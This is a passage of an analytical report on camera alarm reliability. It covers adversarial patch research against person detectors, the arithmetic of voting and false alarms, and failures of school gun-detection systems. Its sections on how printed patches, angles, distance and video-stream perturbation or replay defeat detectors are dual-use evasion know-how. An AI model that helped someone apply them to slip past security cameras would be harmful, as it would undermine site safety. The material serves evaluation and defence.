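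Bayer and colleagues included plain grey and random-noise patches as controls, since any patch hides part of a person. On INRIA Person, noise patches had a negligible effect, so the loss there came from the computed pattern. Noise patches did much more harm on COCO, so part of the loss there must come from covering the person. Mid-grey patches were surprisingly harmful to all the detectors. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, because training programs commonly fill empty parts of an image with this grey.

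These tests favour the attacker in several ways. Each patch was a square centred on the person, with sides three quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's box. It would cover more than a fifth of a box two and a half times as tall as it is wide. The patch also kept its exact colours and always faced the camera. All 28 detectors were trained on COCO, and Bayer and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks transferred better between models with more training data in common. Retraining a detector on footage from the site may therefore make it harder to attack with a ready-made patch, but this experiment did not test that.

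### Printed patterns in front of a real camera

A printed pattern can still fool a detector after passing through the printer, the air, the lens and the encoder. Lee and Kolter showed this early on in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019). Their patch, printed on ordinary paper and filmed with a webcam, suppressed YOLOv3's detections of other objects in the scene, even moving ones. It had less effect on objects farther from it and failed on those that YOLOv3 detected with enough confidence.

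Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured how the effect of such patches depends on the conditions. They filmed household objects and a picture of a person in a fixed indoor scene. In one series of tests, they overlapped a single object with a patch and recorded YOLOv5's confidence in that object. The patch was 11 cm wide for the tennis racket and 7 cm for everything else. The table shows the mean confidence as they turned the patch around the y axis, so that it no longer faced the camera squarely.

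| Patch | Person | Cup | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Turned −60° | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Turned −30° | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Facing the camera | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Turned 30° | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Turned 60° | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

At 60° the patch had lost most of its effect on the person. At 30°, the mean confidence shown for the person would trigger an alarm with a threshold of 0.25 but not one with a threshold of 0.5. The person was also harder to hide than the cup or the bottle, which the detector missed entirely when the patch faced the camera.

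Lighting also affects whether a printed patch works. Schack and colleagues tested Lee and Kolter's patch on YOLOv3, keeping the camera's exposure fixed while they brightened the room. Once the picture was overexposed, detection was as good as without the patch. Dimming the room made little difference. The patch also failed under coloured light in part of the blue and violet range. When they imitated one of the lighting conditions digitally, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.14, compared with 0.40 in the real scene. Digital tests can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a printed pattern.

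The effect also fades with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests of 30 types of printed patch at up to 9 metres. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved away. People are normally harder to detect at a distance, so the patches must have become much less effective. Angle again had a strong effect. Even with defences in place, average precision was 30 to 50% lower when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera than at other angles.

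Much of the loss occurs because the pattern covers fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera. If a camera has a 90° field of view and the detector's input is 640 pixels wide, a sheet of A4 paper 21 cm wide spans about 67 pixels at 1 metre, 17 at 4 metres and 7 at 10 metres. Little of the pattern's detail is left at 10 metres. A lens with a narrower view would extend this range.

Several other studies found that patches worked best at close range. *PapMOT* (2025), which concerns systems that track people through video, reports an effective distance of 0.8 to 4.1 metres. Its patches were made for one tracking system and tested on another, so some transfer is also possible in the physical world. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore the patches, and the attack was strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres. Each combination of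 distance and angle had only 20 trials, so even 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

Tests like these need a control. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested cut-out figures carrying a trained patch, a random patch or no patch. Detection got worse as the camera moved away, even without a trained patch, so researchers who used no controls could attribute misses to the patch that distance alone had caused. The trained patches had less effect at greater distances, and their performance was erratic.

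*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) provides the clearest result on continuous video. A car drove towards a person from 20 metres away. When the person held a blank sheet of paper, the detector found him with a confidence above 0.9. When he wore the printed patch on his chest, YOLOv4-tiny missed him continuously for more than two seconds, from a distance of 4 metres until the car reached him. The car must have averaged less than 2 metres a second over this stretch, so a faster approach would have shortened the gap. YOLOv4-tiny is also a small, old model. Still, a two-second gap is long enough to matter in a system meant to stop a machine.

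Larger patterns can work from farther away, although the results vary. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports objectness score ratios for printed patches on three cars filmed from the air. This ratio is the share of its usual score for "something is here" that the detector still gives the car, so a lower ratio means a more effective patch. In a side street, the mean ratio ranged from 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. In a car park, it was 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 across different cars and lighting.

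### What the helmet study tested

There is much less evidence on protective equipment. Wen and AbouRizk (2024), in *Interpretation Conflict in Helmet Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, warn that logos, stickers, graffiti and text on helmets can easily mislead a recognition system, but they did not test any of these. They applied FGSM with increasing strength to one helmet picture from the internet to attack an image classifier, which gives the whole picture a single label. The label changed from "helmet" to "pencil sharpener" and then to "wool", "mitten" and "dishrag".

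This shows that a computed change can alter the label of one picture, but it gives no failure rate and doesn't involve a detector, a printed pattern, or any variation in distance or angle. Wen and AbouRizk also say that helmets were more vulnerable than safety vests and shoes in extensive experiments, but they give no figures. An ordinary company logo isn't designed to fool a network, so its effect is better treated as a question of unfamiliar input. An installer can test that effect by filming the helmets used on the site.

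### How realistic the threat is

Printed patterns probably do not threaten most surveillance cameras. Many cameras are mounted high and record people from several metres away, at changing angles and in compressed video. In most successful tests, the pattern faced the camera from a few metres away. An intruder cannot always choose his angle and may not know which detector is running. He can also cover the lens or approach from outside the field of view, which is simpler than designing a pattern.

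These objections are much weaker at close range. A camera at a door or beside a machine may see a person from the front at 1 to 4 metres, where several of the tests succeeded. An attacker's uncertainty about which detector is in use offers only partial protection, since patches often work on models they weren't designed for and the attacker can try several public models in advance. If a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, a pattern that works only some of the time may be enough.

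Changing the pixels of a video stream has a much stronger measured effect than a physical attack, but the attacker has to get into the stream first. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes realistic uses of such changes as harder to imagine than physical attacks, and gives the interception of images between two services as one plausible case. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), who studied an attack on a vehicle detector, note that such attacks can also be sensitive to the type, orientation, position and size of the object.

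Someone with access to the stream could replay old footage, which works against any detector. A universal perturbation is harder to prepare, but it leaves the live scene visible. The clock runs and people move normally, so the only sign a guard would see on the screen is that the detection boxes are missing. A check for replayed or frozen video would not detect the perturbation, but a check of the camera's digital signature would.

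The experiments measure what a prepared attacker can achieve but not how often anyone tries, and the motive to try also differs between sites. An intruder has an obvious reason to hide from a security camera. A worker has little to gain from hiding from a system that stops a machine before it injures him, although he might want to avoid being caught without a helmet. Fog, darkness and compression are therefore likely to cause more misses than attackers do when a camera guards a dangerous machine. An operator has more reason to plan for a deliberate attack when the camera is at the entrance to a valuable store.

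## How frame errors become missed and false alarms

An alarm system normally combines detections from many frames before it alerts anyone. This can hide a detector's brief errors, but it can also delay or suppress a true alarm. Frame-level scores don't show which will happen. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) point out in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* that a detector that finds an object in every other frame has the same mAP as one that finds it only in the second half of its appearance. The first detector could trigger an alarm almost at once, while the second would miss the object for the first half of its time in view.

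### From boxes to an alarm

A zone rule checks whether a detected person is standing in a forbidden area. Software commonly takes the middle of the detection box's bottom edge as the position of the feet. If dark trousers blend into a dark floor, the detector may box only the upper body, which moves the bottom edge up the picture. If the camera looks down at an angle, the software then places the person too far from the camera, possibly outside the zone. A zone rule filters out false detections elsewhere in the view but does not correct intermittent errors.

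Voting across frames handles isolated errors. A 3-of-5 rule raises an alarm when at least three of the last five frames contain a detection, so it ignores a single false box and still raises the alarm if the detector misses an object in two of the five frames. The alarm comes at least two frames after the first detection. This delay is negligible at 25 frames a second but lasts at least four seconds on a computer that needs two seconds per frame.

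Some rules also require a minimum duration. The Home Office's i-LIDS guide gives the example of a vehicle parked in a defined zone for more than 60 seconds. Suppose the software checks once a second, restarts its timer after every miss, and makes independent errors. Even with 99% recall, the detector gets through 60 checks without a miss only 55% of the time. With 83% recall, it almost never does. If the timer restarts only after three misses in a row, the chance of reaching 60 seconds at 83% recall rises to about 79%.

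Tracking provides this tolerance by linking detections of the same object. A typical tracker predicts where each known object will be in the next frame and matches the new boxes to these predictions. It treats a new object as tentative until it has detected the object in several frames, and deletes an object after too many misses. *Albireo* (2026), a system for running video detection on small devices, calls brief misses of a visible object "detector flicker". If the tracker deletes an object after one such miss, the object disappears from the output for several frames while the tracker confirms it again. *Albireo* therefore keeps a confirmed object through up to two missed frames if its last real detection scored at least 0.5.

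With a longer tolerance, the tracker may keep reporting someone who has already left. A track can also break while the person is still there. If the tracker gives a loitering man a new identity every 40 seconds, a 60-second timer restarts with each one and never runs out.

Another approach is to smooth the numbers before the threshold is applied. An exponential moving average combines the new value z with the previous smoothed value s:

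sₜ = βzₜ + (1 − β)sₜ₋₁

With β = 0.2 and a confidence threshold of 0.5, if a person appears and scores 0.8 in every frame, the smoothed score passes the threshold in the fifth frame. If the score alternates between 0.8 and 0 from one frame to the next, the smoothed score never rises above about 0.44, so the alarm never sounds even though the detector clearly finds the person in half the frames.

Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, apply this kind of average inside a network and use a small second network to set β for each value. They train it with a penalty for changes between frames. If the penalty is too strong, repeating the first output on every frame gives the lowest training loss, whatever happens in the scene. They derive a limit on the penalty below which a perfectly accurate network could not lower its loss by smoothing away real changes. In image enhancement,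 the method reduced variation between frames by up to about 35% while slightly improving quality. They tested it on depth estimation, segmentation, denoising and enhancement, but not on object detection.

Multi-frame detectors combine features from several frames before they produce boxes. Flow-guided feature aggregation (FGFA), for example, aligns the features using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved, and then adds them up. This can recover an object that is blurred in the current frame. Mao and colleagues found that FGFA raised mAP from 64.2% to 67.5% but also raised their measure of delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. In one example, the ordinary detector's confidence fluctuated strongly, while FGFA's built up slowly.

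Corruption can also disrupt the alignment of features across frames. The optical flow benchmark *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) includes seven corruptions that disturb the match between frames, such as H.264 compression, bit errors and snow that changes from one frame to the next. A detector that uses flow to align features might then add up features from the wrong places, though the benchmark covers only flow, not detection.

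### The arithmetic of voting

Let p be the probability that the detector finds an object in one frame. If errors in different frames are independent, any particular sequence with i hits and n − i misses has the probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n,i) = n! / (i!(n − i)!) such sequences. Adding up every case with at least k hits gives

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = k to n

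For a 3-of-5 rule, this is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The firearm detector described earlier had a recall of about 0.83 on clean pictures and 0.15 under strong noise. The table shows how several rules perform at these two values, at a recall of 0.50, and with a false box that appears in 1% of frames.

| Rule | Recall 0.83 | Recall 0.50 | Recall 0.15 | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 83% | 50% | 15% | 1 in 100 |
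| 1 of 5 | 99.99% | 97% | 56% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.6% | 81% | 16% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 96% | 50% | 3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 39% | 3% | 0.008% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring a detection in at least 3 of 5 frames improves recall when per-frame recall is above one half and reduces it when per-frame recall is below one half. The rule can therefore bring a good detector's recall close to 100% on a clear day and close to zero in bad conditions.

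These figures apply to a single group of five frames, and most events last longer. The ten-second fence climb described earlier spans 250 frames. With a recall of 0.15, the chance that at least one of the 50 separate groups of five contains three hits is

1 − (1 − 0.027)⁵⁰ ≈ 74%

A rule that checks every overlapping group has an even better chance. Requiring five hits in a row is much riskier. The average wait for r successive hits is (1 − pʳ) / ((1 − p)pʳ) frames, where p is the recall per frame. For five hits, that is 9 frames at a recall of 0.83 and about 15,500 at 0.15. At 25 frames a second, the wait grows from less than half a second to more than ten minutes.

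### When the same error repeats

These figures assume that the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. If the errors are fully correlated, the detector either finds the object in all five frames or misses it in all five, so the 3-of-5 rule leaves the single-frame probability of detection unchanged at 83% or 15%. For the weak detector, 15% is better than the 3% it gets with independent errors, but waiting no longer helps, so the ten-second climb still has an 85% chance of going unnoticed.

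Real errors usually lie between these extremes. In a simple model, all five frames share one result in a fraction c of cases and are independent in the rest:

P = c × p + (1 − c) × P(independent)

With c = 0.5, the 3-of-5 rule detects the object in 90% of cases at a recall of 0.83 and in 9% at 0.15.

Sensor noise changes with every frame, so the errors it causes are the closest to independent. With a dirty lens or fog, the detector receives nearly the same damaged picture each time and makes nearly the same mistake, because its calculation is fixed. Compression damage falls in between, since it can last until the next I-frame. Jacob and colleagues' universal perturbation adds one pattern to every frame. The misses it causes are also correlated, and voting would probably suppress many of the few remaining boxes. They leave the perturbation's effect on tracking to future work.

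A second camera protects against a dirty lens but helps much less against fog, which can affect every outdoor camera on the site at once.

Errors are correlated across frames even in clean video, because some objects are harder to detect than others. If a detector had the same independent chance p of finding an object in every frame, the average delay before the first detection would be 1/p − 1 frames, or fewer than six frames even at a recall of 0.15. Mao and colleagues compared this model with the delays for 666 objects in video clips of everyday scenes. For 10.2% of the objects, the detector R-FCN took more than 100 frames to make its first detection, while the model predicted 5.3%. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. The worst cases they show were tiny, blurred or largely hidden objects, which corruption also tends to affect most.

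An installer can estimate the correlation from a labelled recording by counting how often a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next. At a recall of 83%, this would happen after 17% of misses if errors were independent. If the real figure is 80%, assuming independence greatly underestimates how often long gaps occur. Misses should be counted separately for each person, because an average can hide one worker whom the detector never finds.

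### Experiments on corrupted video

Few, if any, experiments measure detection delay or missed events while varying the damage to the video in a controlled way. Most of the evidence comes from tracking scores, clean video or related tasks.

Kirillova, Mirza and colleagues come closest to surveillance conditions. In *Into the Fog* (Kirillova, Mirza and colleagues, 2024), they added simulated fog, or smoke in indoor scenes, to MOT17, a standard collection of videos for tracking pedestrians. The main score in the table, MOTA, counts missed people, false boxes and identity switches over all frames:

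MOTA = 1 − (misses + false boxes + identity switches) / real objects

The distances are the outdoor visibility limits, which are approximate because the software had to estimate depth from the video.

| Tracker | Clear | Below 50 m | Below 20 m | Below 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 76.1% | 72.7% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| TransCenter | 85.5% | 74.6% | 34.3% | 6.3% |
| FairMOT | 73.0% | 59.9% | 24.9% | 4.1% |
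| CenterTrack | 64.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Tracktor++ | 61.8% | 31.7% | 8.2% | 2.5% |

Tracking therefore gave some protection in moderate fog, but all five trackers failed in the densest fog. ByteTrack degraded the least, which Kirillova and colleagues attribute to its use of low-confidence boxes. It tries to match these boxes to people it is already following, while other trackers discard them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the trackers also use different detectors.

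In the densest fog, Tracktor++'s identity switches fell from 217 to 4, but only because the tracker had lost nearly everyone it could have confused. The study doesn't report how many people the tracker never detected or how late it first detected the others, so missed alarms can't be calculated from its results.

The effect also varies widely by type of corruption in drone footage. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (2024) reports that tracking precision fell by an average of 72.9% under zoom blur, but only 6.1% under spatter and 2.5% under rain. These figures are for trackers that follow a chosen target, whereas an alarm system must first detect one.

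*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) measured flicker directly, though on ordinary video. The consistency of detectors from frame to frame ranged from 83.2% to 97.1% on different tracking videos, and mild image processing, such as recompression and sharpening, improved it by up to 5.1% without reducing accuracy. Dutson and colleagues describe how corruption that changes between frames makes flicker worse, but they measured this on tasks other than object detection.

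*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 video-language models, which answer questions about a clip, on clean and damaged versions of the same videos. Obstructed glass lowered accuracy by an average of 20.1 percentage points and defocus by 14.1, compared with 4.4 for bit errors. This is consistent with the idea that lasting damage is worse than brief damage, but the corruptions may also differ in strength, and answering questions is a different task from detection.

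A detector can miss many guns in individual frames and still raise an alarm in most scenes. Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017), in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, ran a handgun detector on seven low-quality videos, six of them film extracts. Frame by frame, it found 46% of the visible guns overall, and between 11% and 60% in individual videos. With an alarm rule that required five successive detections, it still raised the alarm in 27 of 30 scenes.

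If errors were independent, a detector with a recall of 46% would need an average of 86 frames to get five successive hits. The actual result was much better, which suggests that detections came in long runs. The choice of scenes must also have helped, since Olmos and colleagues selected scenes in which a person could see the gun clearly. The failures involved poor contrast, darkness, fast movement or guns in the background. With only 30 scenes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

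Olmos and colleagues report an average alarm time of 0.2 seconds, which probably refers to five frames of recorded video. The detector processed 5.3 frames a second, so a live system would have needed about 0.9 seconds. They also recommend the five-frame rule to avoid false alarms, but they don't report how many remained.

### Counting events

Three measures describe an alarm better than frame scores do:

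- Event-level recall = real events that raised an alarm in time / all real events.
- False alarms per camera-day = false alarms / (number of cameras × days).
- Time to alarm = time of the alarm − time at which the event began.

Counting missed and false alarms requires precise rules. In the i-LIDS tests, a system had ten seconds to report an event, and repeated alarms within that time made no difference. An alarm after twelve seconds counted as both a missed event and a false alarm. Two simultaneous events required two alarms. If a system gave several false alarms in quick succession, the testers logged at most one every five seconds.

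A ten-second time limit may be acceptable for a fence, but a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in that time. For a machine, the limit has to be based on the distance to the hazard and the time the machine needs to stop.

The Home Office combined event recall r and precision p in a weighted score:

F1 = (α + 1)rp / (r + αp)

False alarms mattered less for systems that only started a recording than for those that alerted an operator, so the "recall bias" α was higher for the recording systems. The score is the ordinary F1 when α = 1 and the F2 when α = 4.

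Time to alarm is easy to misread because a missed event has no alarm time. Suppose nine events raise an alarm after 1 second and a tenth after 30 seconds. The average is 3.9 seconds. If the system misses the tenth event, the average improves to 1 second. A fair report gives the share of all events that raised an alarm within each time limit, such as 1, 2 and 10 seconds.

*CaTDet* (2018) compares the average delay to the first detection at equal precision, so that a detector can't look fast by reporting everything. Mao and colleagues object that more confident detections late in an object's appearance raise precision, which allows a lower threshold and makes the first detection seem earlier. They fix the number of false boxes per real object instead. Their metric is also more sensitive to delay than mAP. When they deleted the first five detections of every object, mAP fell only from 64% to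 63%, but the measured delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

### False alarms and rare events

A tiny error rate can produce many false alarms because a camera makes so many decisions. At one decision a second, a camera makes 86,400 a day. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, 100 cameras produce

100 × 86,400 × 0.000001 = 8.64 false alarms a day

or about 0.09 per camera-day. With independent errors and a 3-of-5 rule, a detector could reach one in a million even if about one frame in 215 contained a false box. But a coat on a hook or a reflection in a window can look like a person in every frame, and voting then gives no protection. A timer can limit the number of repeated alerts, but it can't turn a false detection into a correct one.

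A false-alarm rate measured on separate pictures is therefore a poor guide to how often an individual camera will give false alarms. One of the fire detectors discussed earlier raised a false alarm on 2.4% of harmless pictures. This could mean that every camera gives a false alarm 2.4% of the time, or that one scene in 42 sets off the detector continuously and the others never do. The second is probably closer to the truth, because the things that fool the detector are often lasting features of the scene.

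Precision depends even more strongly on where the system runs. If a site has E real events a day, an event-level recall of R and F false alarms a day, then

precision in service = E × R / (E × R + F)

Suppose the 100-camera system detects 96% of events. In a test with 100 staged events and 24 hours of footage from one camera, it would produce 96 correct alarms and, on average, 0.09 false ones, a precision of 99.9%. The table shows how the same system would perform in service.

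| Real events at the whole site | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ten a day | 53% |
| One a day | 10% |
| One a week | 1.6% |
| One a year | 0.03% |

The detector is the same, but the test contained far more events per hour than the site does. False alarms per camera-day is a better figure to apply to the site, provided the test footage resembles the site's.

With one real event a week, the operator receives about 61 alarms a week, of which 60 are false. If fog then cuts event-level recall from 96% to 15% without affecting the false alarms, the weekly average falls by less than one alarm. An operator who tracked only the number of alarms would almost certainly not notice that the system now misses most real events.

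For half the alarms at this site to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one per camera every two years. If a test records no false alarms, and false alarms occur independently, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3 divided by the number of camera-days. One camera-day without a false alarm is therefore compatible with a rate of three a day. Supporting the required rate would take about 2,200 camera-days without a false alarm, which is six years of video from one camera or 22 days from all 100.

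## What deployed camera alarms have shown

Few operators publish false-alarm rates or event-level recall, so most of what the public knows about deployed camera alarms comes from incidents. The best documented incidents are in American schools. Hundreds of school buildings probably use some form of AI weapons detection, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Omnilert and ZeroEyes, the suppliers in the cases below, both run software on a school's existing security cameras to look for visible guns and have people check what it finds.

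A camera alarm system in Maryland mistook a crisp packet for a gun, and another in Florida mistook a clarinet for one. In Tennessee, a third raised no alarm before a fatal shooting. No published evidence links any of these failures to corrupted or manipulated video. They show the harm a false or missed alarm can cause, and how human review can fail.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school system introduced Omnilert in 2023. The district has said the system covers more than 7,000 cameras, while Maryland's Inspector General for Education later counted 9,500. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or validate it by notifying the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

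On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a packet of Doritos. The times below come from the school system and the police, except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
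| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 pm | The police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

Two groups of reviewers had already seen the alert and reached opposite conclusions. Omnilert's monitoring team checked the image first and forwarded it because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesman said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The district's team, which also received a short video and the camera's location, correctly cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the principal acted on the original alert eleven minutes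 later.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's investigators concluded that the principal had missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, she opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to zoom in. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The investigators warned that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook a separate text message canceling the alert.

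Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The investigators recommended reviewing that number, training staff and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations. Officials said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because there were no attendance logs.

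The principal's own doubts also seem not to have reached the police. She wrote to the resource officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by the technology site Ars Technica. After the alert had passed through the principal and the resource officer, police responded to a report of a person with a weapon.

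It is still unclear what made the software react. The investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an object that extended slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way he held it. Both explanations are plausible, but looking at a picture is a poor way to find out why a neural network responded to it. It would be better to vary the lighting, the packet and the hand one at a time and rerun the detector. Outsiders can't do this because Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

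The investigators also found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and movement, not race. Allen, who is Black, and his family had asked whether race played a part, and his grandfather still believes it did. A detector can make more errors with one group than another even if race is not among its inputs, so settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups. Even if the detector were unbiased, people could still show bias in how they respond to its alerts.

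### What the lawsuit alleges

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several others. No court has ruled on their claims. According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the officials who cancelled the alert had recognised the object as a bag of crisps. The principal later took a screenshot from the original alert and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. At least six police cars came, and officers handcuffed and searched all four students.

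The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, their lawyer says the principal "overrides the cancellation", but the inspector general found that she had not noticed it. If she knew about the cancellation, the main failure was that one person could restart a response the safety team had ended; otherwise, it was how the system communicated the decision. Either way, the police had no effective way to check whether the alert was still active.

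According to the complaint, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If that is the detector's score, only a threshold above 0.9 would have stopped this alert, and a threshold that high could discard many correct detections. The rating can be read as a 90% chance that Allen was holding a gun only if someone has checked that nine out of ten alerts with this score show a gun.

Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit.

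### A clarinet that passed human review

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, a student's clarinet triggered a ZeroEyes alert and a "code red" lockdown. ZeroEyes sends images of suspected guns to analysts at its monitoring centre, who are supposed to confirm them before anyone contacts the school or the police. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. That would have made the analysts' task harder.

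The way analysts receive the images may add to the difficulty. ZeroEyes told Undark that its monitoring screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy, but the analyst doesn't see the student take the clarinet out of its case. The first image the analyst sees is one the software has already flagged as a possible weapon.

A second reviewer adds little if both see the same misleading still image and make the same mistake, just as voting across video frames fails when the same error repeats. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers had a video clip as well as a still image, but the principal also watched the video and still called for help.

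### The gun the cameras did not see

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert camera system raised no alarm. According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, the company's chief executive said the gun had not been visible to the cameras and that the system had not failed to recognise it.

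Omnilert later told Undark that the student had not brandished the weapon within view of "cameras running visual gun detection". The company said it had since advised schools to turn on detection for all eligible cameras where feasible. Given that advice, a camera without gun detection may have had a better view, but the statement is not enough to tell.

Frame-level recall does not count a gun under a jacket or outside the camera's view as a miss, because the people who label test images can draw boxes only around visible guns. Event-level recall counts any shooting that sets off no alarm as a miss. A detector could therefore find every gun in its test images and still miss most attacks at a school with poor camera coverage.

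Even with a clear view of the gun, an alert might have come too late to prevent the shots. The review at Kenwood took one to two minutes, several times as long as the shooting at Antioch. An alert could have helped if the gun had been visible in a corridor beforehand, and a later one could still have helped direct the police. Neither would have helped much if the student drew the gun just before firing.

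A survivor has sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert advertised "unparalleled reliability" when it knew or should have known that the system had serious limitations. The school district says the system works but can't work everywhere.

### Why the published counts give neither precision nor recall

ZeroEyes has sent about 4,000 alerts to customers nationwide in 2026, and more than 160 of them led to police apprehensions, a company executive told KTNV. That ratio, about 4%, is not the system's precision, which is the share of alerts that showed a real gun. An apprehension doesn't establish that there was a gun. At Kenwood, police detained four students and found only crisps. An alert about a real gun may also not lead to an apprehension if the person with the gun has left or is carrying it legally.

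It isn't clear what counts as an alert either. A member of the security team at a Las Vegas school that uses ZeroEyes told KTNV that staff are notified even of things that are only "somewhat suspicious". The total may therefore include messages that weren't reports of a gun, and may leave out false detections that analysts stopped before the customer saw them. Recall can't be calculated because nobody has counted the guns that passed the cameras without triggering an alert.

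Other published counts have similar gaps. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but this total includes both real and fake ones. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that an AI detection system in one school district identified six real firearms. This shows that such a system can be useful, but calculating its detection rate would also require the number of guns it missed.

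Staff in Baltimore County have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit describes the rest as false positives. That is reasonable if the aim is to find threats, but in some of those cases the detector may have correctly identified a realistic toy or an officer's pistol.

The students' lawyer says the system produces 12 false positives a day in the county. If he is right, and the system covers 9,500 cameras, each camera produces a false positive about once every two years. That is a very low rate for a single camera, so the low share of real threats among the alarms is more because guns are rare in these schools than because the detector is poor.

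Twelve alerts a day would come to about 4,400 a year in this one county, more than ZeroEyes has reported for all its customers so far in 2026. This difference does not establish that ZeroEyes is more accurate, because the two companies may set different thresholds and their reviewers may remove false detections at different stages.

### The case for sending every suspicious picture to a person

Omnilert argues that its software should send anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. The superintendent at the time of the Kenwood incident defended the system similarly, saying it had done its job by prompting people to take a look. ZeroEyes argues that a camera can reveal a gun before anyone fires it, whereas a system that listens for gunshots can't. Both companies' systems use cameras that schools already own.

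These are serious arguments. If an alert costs only a minute of a reviewer's time, it makes sense to accept a great many false ones to catch one real gun. In general, an alert is worth sending when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the gun is real, M the harm that the alert could prevent and F the cost of a false alert. M is very large when a gun is visible early enough for someone to intervene. But F has two parts:

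F = cost of the review + q × cost of an armed response

q is the probability that a false alert leads to an armed response despite the review. The vendors' argument is strongest when q is close to zero. With 12 false alerts a day, armed police would still go to a school about four times a year even if the review stopped 99.9% of them. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, officers searched Parkville High School, in the same county, because of an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

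The size of M is also uncertain. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but that their real-world success is still unknown. There is little or no empirical evidence that they have prevented a school shooting. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, says he has never seen one in which a lack of notification was the problem. Officials in Seminole County, Florida, where the clarinet caused a lockdown, call their system an effective deterrent. Any deterrent effect would not appear in the alert counts, and the district gave no figures on confirmed threats. Baltimore County officials showed a councilman examples in which Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes, but their public statement doesn't describe any of them.

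### Alarm fatigue

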